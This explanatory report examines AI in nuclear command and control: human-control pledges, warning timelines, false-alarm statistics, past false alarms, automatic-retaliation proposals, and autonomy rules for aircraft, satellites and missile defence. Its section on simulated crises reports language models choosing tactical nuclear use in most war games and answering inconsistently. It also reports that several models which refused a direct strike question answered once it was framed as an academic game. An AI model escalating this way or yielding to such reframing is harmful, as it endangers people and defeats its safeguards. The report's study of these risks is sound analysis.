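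The table applies the plain words of each pledge to each link. The governments have not published such a breakdown, so they might read their own texts differently.

| Link | What AI could do there | US, British and French pledges, 2022 | US-Chinese statement, 2024 | Section 1638 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Find launches in satellite and radar data | Covered if "critical" | Not covered | Not covered |
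| Assessment | Judge whether an attack is real | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Planning | Match weapons to targets and draft options | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Presidential conference | Summarise events and recommend an option | Covered | Covered | Covered only by implication |
| Order transmission | Route and authenticate the order | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
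| Maintenance | Predict which parts will fail | Probably not covered | Not covered | Partly, where it affects how weapons function |
| Cyber defence | Detect and block intruders | Unclear | Not covered | Partly, where it affects the checking of orders |

Even where the 2022 pledges apply, they would be hard to keep literally. A satellite produces far more data than people can inspect, so software has to discard most of it before anyone sees it. Realistically, the human in the loop would be an officer who approves each alert before it goes further. That officer can reject false alarms but won't see a real launch if the software has discarded the data showing it.

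Cyber defence poses another problem, because it may become clear only afterwards whether an action was "critical to informing" a nuclear decision. Suppose a program detects unusual traffic on a link from a radar station and cuts the connection, as designed. If an attack were under way, the president would have to assess it without that radar's data. No one involved would have thought of cutting the link as a nuclear decision.

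A human can therefore approve a launch after AI has shaped everything he sees. Imagine that satellites detect nine heat sources. Software classifies two as sunlight reflected off clouds and seven as missiles heading for US bases. A second program, trained on much of the same data, rates an attack as highly likely, and an officer with ninety seconds to decide accepts the rating. That morning's intelligence summary, written with help from a language model, had described the enemy's leaders as preparing for war. Planning software offers the president three ways to strike back and lists waiting for more information on a second page. He picks the first option, staff send the order and crews turn their launch keys.

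People approved the warning, the strike and the launch, so all the pledges might appear to have been honored, and the US-Chinese statement certainly would have been. If the seven missiles appeared only because of a fault in the first program, the second program's agreement would have been weak confirmation, because both were trained on the same data. The president would have had no reason to suspect this unless someone told him which parts of the briefing came from AI. Shanahan wants US leaders to require, at a minimum, disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options.

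It is hard to judge how close this is to real practice. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal command procedures. But he also quotes Cotton as saying that Strategic Command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". The two statements are consistent only if Cotton meant decisions outside the formal nuclear process, or if preparing information for a decision does not count as part of that process. Shanahan considers indirect use, through neighbouring systems, "all but certain".

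### The General Assembly resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution is broader than any national pledge. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. This would cover every link in the table that belongs to those systems, including the warning software.

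The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain in relevant forums how they put those policies into practice. The explanations are voluntary and "without prejudice to national security", so a government can withhold whatever it considers sensitive. A General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind states, even though this one uses the word "demands".

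The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly took note of the pledges by the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France and urged other states to make similar declarations. Three of those four voted against the resolution, and China did not vote for it.

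The opponents' reasons are not entirely clear, and a vote against the resolution isn't evidence that a state wants machines to control its weapons. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American objection to "creating a global governance regime", but the US delegation was explaining its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general. Klare treats the nuclear vote as part of the same outlook, which is plausible for Washington but doesn't explain why Britain and France opposed a demand so close to their own pledge. They may have objected to the surrounding text, which calls disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use and presses them to publish doctrine.

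### The nine nuclear-armed states

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have made no publicly known comparable national pledge. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all nuclear weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained. If "nuclear weapon states" means all nine, then China, India and Pakistan abstained, because they are not on the list of opponents.

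| State | Public position on human control | Vote on the 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 Review and joint paper, section 1638, 2024 statement with China | Against |
| United Kingdom | 2022 joint paper | Against |
| France | 2022 joint paper | Against |
| China | 2024 statement with the United States | Abstained |
| Russia | No comparable pledge known | Against |
| India | No comparable pledge known | Abstained, on the reading above |
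| Pakistan | No comparable pledge known | Abstained, on the reading above |
| Israel | No comparable pledge known; does not confirm having nuclear weapons | Against |
| North Korea | No comparable pledge known | Against |

Silence about human control of nuclear weapons means different things in different countries. Israel does not admit to owning nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to keep humans in charge of them. Russia inherited Perimeter, a system that Soviet engineers built so that a launch order could go out even if a first strike had killed the leadership. By most public accounts, a crew in a bunker would still have to act. Russia has also developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. McGuire says Poseidon worries the United States partly because of the risk of accidental use.

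North Korea has come closest to announcing that it would launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The law does not mention AI, and "automatic" may mean only that officers would fire on standing orders.

### The 2026 NPT conference

The General Assembly's resolution had asked treaty meetings to develop common understandings on human control. The NPT review conference, which nearly every state was entitled to attend, opened in New York less than five months later. Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that humanity must never cede control over nuclear weapons, as RTTNews reported in *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026).

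The conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to submit the final draft for adoption, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The conference therefore adopted no wording on AI and made no new commitment on human control.

AI does not appear to have caused the failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames several countries that were ready to hinder progress and the five recognised nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. Both accounts suggest that even an uncontroversial sentence on AI could fail at such a conference, because a single dispute on another subject can block the whole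 document. Even a successful conference would have had limited reach, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### The four tests

Most of these instruments pass the first test because they mention AI in nuclear decisions or command systems. The 2022 joint paper does not mention AI, though its wording is broad enough to include it.

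Few of these rules set a condition that someone could check. An inspector at a US missile base could confirm that crews must turn keys before a missile launches, the sort of human action that section 1638 protects. But she could not confirm "human control" of the president's decision, because none of the texts specifies what he must know about the AI used to prepare his briefing, or which of its outputs a person must have verified independently.

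The third test is who a rule binds. Section 1638 is law, but it gives no named official a duty, so after an accident it would be hard to say who had broken it. The pledges bind governments politically but not legally. The Senate committee's ban would do better on this test because it would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for a defined decision.

No outside body checks any of these commitments. Congress can demand classified briefings about American systems, but it has no such access to Chinese or Russian ones. The House's version of the fiscal 2027 defence policy bill would create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting and analysing AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. If that programme covered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), investigators would at least have a record of a false alarm from warning software.

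## Would AI make nuclear decisions safer or more dangerous?

The best argument for putting AI into nuclear command is that it could prevent false alarms, but it could also cause them, which is the most serious objection. AI would probably make nuclear decisions safer where it checks sensors, filters out false missile tracks and finds intruders in networks, as long as people can compare its output with evidence it did not process. The case for letting it advise a president on how to respond is much weaker, and the case for automatic retaliation is weaker still. Adoption seems slow for now. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although AI is starting to be used in cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications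 (NC3).

### The case for AI in warning and advice

Supporters first point to the amount of data that operators must handle. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attack, used to keep data from different sensors in separate systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture so that operators can assess threats faster.

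AI might also catch signals that people miss. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, opposes automated launch but gives one of the best examples in favour of automated analysis. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographs of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, US commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island without this evidence that warheads might already be there. Software could have matched the photographs within minutes, but it would also have matched many harmless ships, so analysts would still have had to recognise which match mattered.

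Other tools could reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Programs could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or flag odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Agahi presents these as possibilities and gives no test results.

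Engineers are already replacing analogue parts of NC3 with digital ones, which Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, expects to bring more speed and resilience but also new weaknesses. The argument for using AI in cyber defence is that a program can watch every connection in a digital network all day, which human staff cannot do.

US Strategic Command now accepts much of this. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI, whereas by 2025 General Cotton wanted AI to speed up decisions. His written statement to Congress also repeated the 2022 promise of a human in the loop almost word for word, so the promise survived the change of administration, at least in a commander's testimony.

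### A time budget for launch under attack

Supporters also hope that faster analysis would give a president more time. The time pressure comes mainly from launch under attack, the option of firing before enemy warheads land. This idea already appears in a 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which presents "a fire on warning doctrine" as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles (extracts in National Security Archive, 2019).

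Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, sets out what would happen if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rockets |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are |
| 4 to 9 | Staff alert the president and connect advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command explains the threat and the options |
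| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates; radars confirm the attack by minute 15 |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order and prepare the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

On this timetable the president has seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports estimates of less than 10 minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two or three at most. The estimates probably differ because analysts allow different amounts of time for checking the warning and launching the missiles.

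Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service. Blair allows five minutes between the president's decision and the first American launch. If all the other steps took as long as in the table, the president would have to decide at minute 10, as the briefing ended, with no time to deliberate.

AI could shorten only some of these steps. Suppose it cut the warning teams' first assessment from three minutes to one. The president could then start deliberating at minute 8 and have nine minutes instead of seven. But radars cannot confirm an attack until the missiles come into view, so he would spend the two extra minutes with satellite evidence alone. The longest step before he starts deliberating is getting people on the line, and AI would do little to speed that up.

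*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, lists better decision-support tools among the options for giving presidents more time. Its main recommendations are to prepare advisers better, make nuclear forces and NC3 harder to destroy, and improve both warning before a launch and assessment after an attack. AI could contribute to warning and assessment. The study also recommends keeping the ability to launch promptly, because it complicates an enemy's plans and so makes an attack less likely.

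Changing the policy might save more time than any software. In Blair's timetable, US submarines start firing at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers attack hours later. The main reasons to hurry are therefore that the land-based missiles might be destroyed and that the president might be killed or cut off. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing launch under attack with "decide under attack", an idea from the retired admiral James Winnefeld. The president could order a delayed strike, which the forces would carry out even if he died, but he could cancel it if the warning turned out to be false. The paper acknowledges that an enemy might fake a signal well enough to prompt the order, then cut communications before he could cancel it.

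### Why most alarms would be false

A president needs to know how likely an attack warning is to be true, however much time there is to decide. People tend to overestimate that likelihood when attacks are very rare.

Suppose that one in a million of the events a warning sensor examines is a real attack. The sensor detects 99.9% of real attacks (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events (its false-alarm rate). Out of a billion events, 1,000 would be attacks, and the sensor would flag 999 of them. It would also flag about a million harmless events, so only about 0.1% of its alarms would be real.

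Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before the alarm, the odds of an attack are one to a million. An alarm multiplies them by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 0.999 / 0.001, or 999, raising them to about one to a thousand. If a second sensor also raises an alarm and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds rise by another factor of 999, to roughly even.

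| Arrangement | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 999 | About 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 998 | About 1,000 | 50% |
| Two sensors that share 1% of their false alarms | 998 | About 11,000 | 8% |
| Two sensors that share all their errors | 999 | About 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

These figures are invented, and real warning systems look for many missiles at once, which makes an attack easier to recognise. But the third row matters for AI because it shows that the second sensor loses most of its benefit even if only one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors.

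The US military already uses both satellites and radars to detect missile attacks, and a cloud that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. If the same AI model interpreted both, a single fault in the model could produce two false alarms that looked independent. Combining all the data into one score would make the fault harder to notice, because an officer could no longer tell which sensors agreed.

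AI could instead lower the false-alarm rate. For alarms from one sensor to be right half the time, software would have to cut the rate a thousandfold, to one false alarm per million harmless events. Showing with 95% confidence that it had done so would require testing it on about three million harmless events in a row without a false alarm.

The starting odds of an attack are also higher in a severe crisis. Perhaps one event in a thousand would be an attack, so a single sensor's alarm would have about an even chance of being real, and officers would be right to take it more seriously. But if they believed there was a crisis because of a mistaken AI-written intelligence summary, that mistake would make a false alarm more convincing.

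A precise number can be misleading. "99.9% confident" on a screen might mean that the program recognised 99.9% of missiles in tests, even though the chance that this particular alarm is real could be one in a thousand.

### Four false alarms

In October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a missile attack with, by the usual account, 99.9% certainty. It had picked up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway. Officers had good reason to doubt the report because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. AI might not have helped. A program trained on simulated missile tracks could have made the same mistake if nobody had thought to include lunar echoes in the training data. A simple rule to reject echoes that took too long to return would have been enough to prevent it, since an echo from the Moon takes over two and a half seconds, far longer than one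 from a missile.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live system. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. An AI model that received only the training data would probably have confirmed the attack, since the scenario was meant to look real. A program that compared the screens with the raw sensor data would have caught the error sooner, though officers found it within minutes.

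AI would have been most useful in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip made warning displays show missiles that did not exist, and bomber crews started their engines. The number of missiles displayed kept changing in ways that made no sense, so fault-detection software of the kind Agahi describes would probably have spotted the problem quickly. Ordinary error-checking could have done so too.

In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. Getto (2026) writes in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was untested and did not report the alert to his superiors. In other accounts, he reported it as a malfunction. Petrov later said he had also reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. A model trained on examples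 of reflected sunlight might have rejected the alarm, but one trained only on launches might have repeated the satellites' error. Getto asks what Petrov would have done with dozens of high-confidence alerts instead of one.

In each case, people found the mistake by checking the alarm against knowledge or data from outside the faulty system. AI would clearly have helped in one case and possibly in two others, mostly by doing the same check faster. These are only the alarms that became public, so they cannot be used to estimate how often warning systems fail or people catch the failures.

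### Scarce data, spoofing and automation bias

Falcone and colleagues worry that AI would make this outside check harder. They imagine a sergeant at a warning base in Colorado in 2028 who has always tested alarms against the raw sensor data, but can no longer access those data because of new machine-learning tools. He has less than two minutes to report an incoming missile and can only decide whether to believe the program.

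Missile-warning software may have little real data to learn from, because no country has suffered a large missile attack. Developers would have to train it partly on simulations, which would depend on intelligence about enemy weapons. A model trained too narrowly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Supporters reply that existing sensors already collect plenty of data. They do for rocket launches, which should help a program recognise a missile, but that data is much less useful for deciding whether a launch is a test, a mistake or the start of a war.

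Enemies can also feed the program false data, a tactic called spoofing. Falcone and colleagues expect a major nuclear power to try to hide real missiles, and a weaker state or a terrorist group to simulate missiles, hoping to start a war between others. The false-alarm calculation covers neither case, because it treats errors as accidents. An attacker who understood both sensors could deceive them at the same time.

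Automation bias is especially dangerous in early warning. If there is no attack for ten years, a program that reports "no attack" every day will be right every day, even if it would miss a real attack. Its operators will have learned to trust it without ever seeing it detect one.

Experiments suggest that this trust depends on how much people know about AI. In a test published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some of them with advice from an AI system or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to accept its advice too readily, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers behave the same way, a short training course could make them worse at catching errors than no course at all. However,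 the participants were members of the public, and their decisions had no consequences.

Faster analysis might also leave less time for thought. If software delivered an assessment two minutes sooner, a military could give the president two more minutes to decide or plan to launch two minutes earlier. A rival that expected an earlier launch might then speed up its own procedures. The technical arguments for AI don't show which of these would happen.

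### Automatic retaliation

A few strategists want AI to do more than advise. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre) would soon leave a president too little time to respond. The president would have at most six minutes, and perhaps none if an attack destroyed the command system first. They considered attacking pre-emptively, using mobile missiles that could survive a first strike, and placing weapons close to Russia and China to put those countries under the same time pressure. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from a list the president had already approved, and order it.

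They described the system in more detail five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Soon after an election, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During a real attack, manual mode would remind him of the response he had chosen for the most similar scenario. Automatic mode would select that response and authorise the launch by itself. A president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the enemy, in the hope of deterring a strike meant to kill him before he could respond.

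Lowther and McGiffin say presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president might face the decision for the first time with missiles in the air. That is a fair concern, but a president could rehearse without an automatic mode, or without any AI.

They model their system partly on Perimeter, the Soviet system that Russia is believed to keep in service. By their account, leaders switch Perimeter on when they fear losing control of their forces. If it then loses contact with them, it launches missiles that broadcast firing codes to the rest of the arsenal. Most public accounts add that Perimeter needs its human crew and also checks for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. The American version would respond to incoming missiles before any had landed, so it would be much more exposed to false alarms than Perimeter.

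O'Brien replied that the threat was exaggerated. Over long distances, Russia's Avangard glider takes longer to arrive than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives more warning. The Poseidon underwater drone could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters, which is inland in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could surprise Washington, but that has been true for decades. He also doubted that software could cope with a war in which sensors were failing and the enemy was feeding it false data. He preferred mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, or sealed orders aboard submarines for use if the government is destroyed.

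As a safeguard, the proposal would require several algorithms of different designs to agree before an assessment went forward, and a person would step in if they disagreed. Different designs would help with some faults, but algorithms that use the same satellite data would still share many errors, and sharing even a few removes most of the benefit. Bringing in a person would also use up the minutes that the system is supposed to save, and an enemy could cause that delay deliberately by confusing just one of the algorithms.

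Matching an attack to a response chosen in advance would be risky even if the warning were right. A president might decide in January to answer an attack on American missile silos with a large strike on Russian bases. In July, two missiles might hit one remote silo field, and Russian officials might call to say that a commander had fired them without orders. The president might want to wait, but the system would already have carried out the closest choice on its list.

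Automatic mode would break the American promise of 2022, and no nuclear-armed state is known to have announced plans for such an AI system. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having said "in some form" that humans will stay in control. The seven include Russia, India and Pakistan, which have made no known pledge as specific as the American one.

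### Language models in simulated crises

Most experiments on AI advice in a nuclear crisis use language models, the technology behind chatbots. The early experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are obsolete. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let models run invented nations in a war game. Most models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China and found that the models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts'.

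*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one.

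Claude crossed the threshold of using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because accidents made its already extreme choices more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

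In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. When there was a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won three-quarters of its games. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, testing a model only in calm conditions would reveal little about how it would behave in a launch-under-attack decision.

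These rates are limited evidence. Each model played a leader only 14 times, including in games against a copy of itself, so one result changes its rate by about seven percentage points. The models were also trying to win while playing roles that Payne had written, including a leader who was meant to be unpredictable. A model that plays a reckless leader convincingly might still give a president cautious advice.

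The language and framing of a question can change a model's answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same history of nine rounds of conflict and asked for one decision, varying only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about launching a strike, but all nine took part when the question was framed as an academic game. This is another reason not to assume that models would advise an official the way they behave in a game.

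Jensen and colleagues ran the largest recent test. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight American and Chinese models answered 9,514 versions of them five times each, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The share of answers that either threatened or used them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. That share averaged 31% when models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear policies.

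The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others; DeepSeek did so in 42%. An officer who asked such a model only once could be advised to threaten nuclear attack without learning that a second try would have produced a milder recommendation. But consistency does not guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

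Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts on the scenarios, so their results cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than the people they would advise. They also gave the models a fixed list of options, with no way to ask for more information or consult an ally. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation.

None of these war games tests missile-warning software, which Mishra and Reiner describe as narrow and often rule-based. They also don't test decision support directly, because a model that plays a president makes the decision itself instead of advising a person. Researchers could measure how AI advice changes people's decisions by giving serving officers the same warning data with and without it, planting errors in some of the advice, and counting how many errors the officers catch before time runs out.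 Horowitz and Kahn's experiment comes closer to this than any of the war games, but its participants were identifying aircraft, not making decisions about nuclear weapons.

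## What governs AI in combat aircraft, satellites and missile defence?

Directive 3000.09 covers armed aircraft and missile interceptors but leaves out most satellites. No treaty in force deals with autonomy in any of them, although the law of war applies to all. A person usually has time to choose a combat aircraft's targets. A missile defence crew has minutes to choose targets while a warhead coasts through space, but almost no time while the missile's engine is still burning.

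### Combat aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. The Air Force now wants at least 500 of them by 2032, more than it had recently planned, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). The first two models are General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) explains that the Air Force buys the aircraft and the software that flies their missions under separate contracts. Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* quotes a general as saying on 28 September that the service was still "getting close" to choosing among the software suppliers.

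The programme builds on tests of the X-62A, an F-16 that engineers modified so that AI could fly it. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. Safety pilots were on board but never had to take over. Over 21 flights, the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The tests showed that AI could fly hard manoeuvres close to another jet, but not whether it could decide what to attack.

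The newer tests come closer to that decision. On 15 July 2026 a prototype of Anduril's jet fired a real missile at a simulated target. Anduril's software received the target data and a human authorised the shot, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026). The article also reports the Air Force's promise that a human will always decide whether to release a weapon. In October an F-22 pilot gave the same type of jet broad instructions in flight, and the jet's software worked out how to carry them out, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

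The directive becomes hard to apply when instructions are broad. Suppose the F-22 pilot sees three enemy aircraft on her screen and tells the uncrewed jet to attack the second. The jet is then semi-autonomous, because she selected the target. If she tells it to attack any hostile aircraft that comes within 40 kilometres, the jet selects the target and is autonomous. Both orders could go over the same radio to the same software. If the software can accept the broader order, the jet needs both rounds of senior approval, even if pilots only give the narrower one.

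The Air Force calls the planned aircraft semi-autonomous. Tan warns that people routinely confuse that term with "operator-supervised", which describes an autonomous weapon that someone is watching. Outsiders cannot check which label fits, because the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its reviews.

Supervised weapons are also exempt from the senior review if they protect a crewed platform from sudden or massed attack. The U.S. Department of Defense includes "networked defense", in which the weapon need not be on the platform it protects. An uncrewed jet that shot down missiles heading for the F-22 would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the jet would qualify if it attacked the fighter that fired them, because the exemption covers only "materiel targets" and the directive's main text does not settle whether a crewed aircraft is one.

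After a software update, a weapon needs a new review if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones, but the directive gives no measure of a substantial difference. Engineers who change code as fast as the X-62A team did would have to make that judgement every few weeks.

### Satellites and the Outer Space Treaty

Software already does much of the work of avoiding collisions in orbit. It matches radar and telescope sightings to a catalogue of tens of thousands of objects and predicts which will pass too close to each other. SpaceX's Starlink satellites also manoeuvre automatically to avoid collisions, hundreds of thousands of times a year.

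Armed forces also want satellites that can manoeuvre around an opponent's. In March 2025 General Michael Guetlein, then the Space Force's second in command, said that five Chinese objects had practised what he called dogfighting in space. On 14 September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States has "space control weapons" in orbit. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, no American official had said so as plainly before.

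Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to tracking software or to a satellite that only manoeuvres to avoid debris. It would apply to an autonomous weapon in orbit, but one that only jammed other satellites would probably be exempt from the senior review because it would use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. A satellite built to refuel others is harder to classify, because its refuelling arm could also break another satellite's antenna.

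The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. States may put conventional weapons in orbit, and a nuclear missile may pass through space on its way to a target.

The treaty does not mention autonomy. It makes each state responsible for what its armed forces and companies do in space and requires "continuing supervision" of the companies. A government therefore cannot deny responsibility for a contractor's satellite, but the treaty does not require anyone to monitor the satellite's decisions.

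If a US military satellite automatically swerved to avoid debris and hit a Chinese one, China could claim compensation under a related 1972 convention only if the United States, or people for whom it is responsible, were at fault. China might blame the engineers who tested the software or the operator who left it on overnight, but neither agreement explains how to judge fault when a program made the decision and everyone followed the procedures.

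### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is President Trump's planned shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Guetlein, who now runs it, expects the first stage by 2028. The first stage would mostly connect existing systems and is meant to deter a limited attack or a strike intended to kill America's leaders. A second stage would follow by 2035. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that does everything Trump ordered, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

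The most ambitious part of Golden Dome is a fleet of interceptors in orbit. They would carry no nuclear weapons, so the Outer Space Treaty allows them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned space-based defences, but the United States left it in 2002. Twelve companies are now building prototypes and must pass four tests, the last of which checks that an interceptor works with the rest of the system. Guetlein says he will decide on production only after that test, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. Flight tests should begin in 2027 and purchases could follow in 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*.

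Guetlein said in September that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerates. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD wants a network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated and which shots the system would then take by itself. They looked for a contract to write those rules and found none. Their model is Israel, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds because officials wrote the rules in advance. That model only partly applies, because a false siren sends people to a shelter unnecessarily, whereas a mistaken interception could destroy a Russian rocket carrying a satellite.

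### Why the exemption matters

Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from needing senior officials' approval, mainly because of missile defence. A crew defending a base against thirty missiles could not approve every shot. A battery on the base clearly qualifies for the exemption, so its makers can give it an automatic mode without that approval.

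The exemption fits Golden Dome badly. It covers "local defense" of "installations with personnel", but an interceptor above the Sea of Japan is not local to Boston, and Boston is not an installation. A lawyer for the programme could reply that the directive accepts networked defence by a weapon far from the base it protects. If that argument prevailed, the programme would only have to document its own conclusion that the exemption applies. Otherwise, the interceptors would need both rounds of senior approval. Guetlein's peacetime mode would not change this, because the interceptors would still have an autonomous mode.

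The software that assigns interceptors to missiles raises a similar question, because it has no warhead and a programme might not treat it as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software selects and engages targets in exactly the directive's sense, and that the overdue update should state this explicitly. The argument is persuasive for Golden Dome. Without that change, officials could approve the interceptor without ever examining the software that determines when to fire it.

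### A time budget for a burning missile

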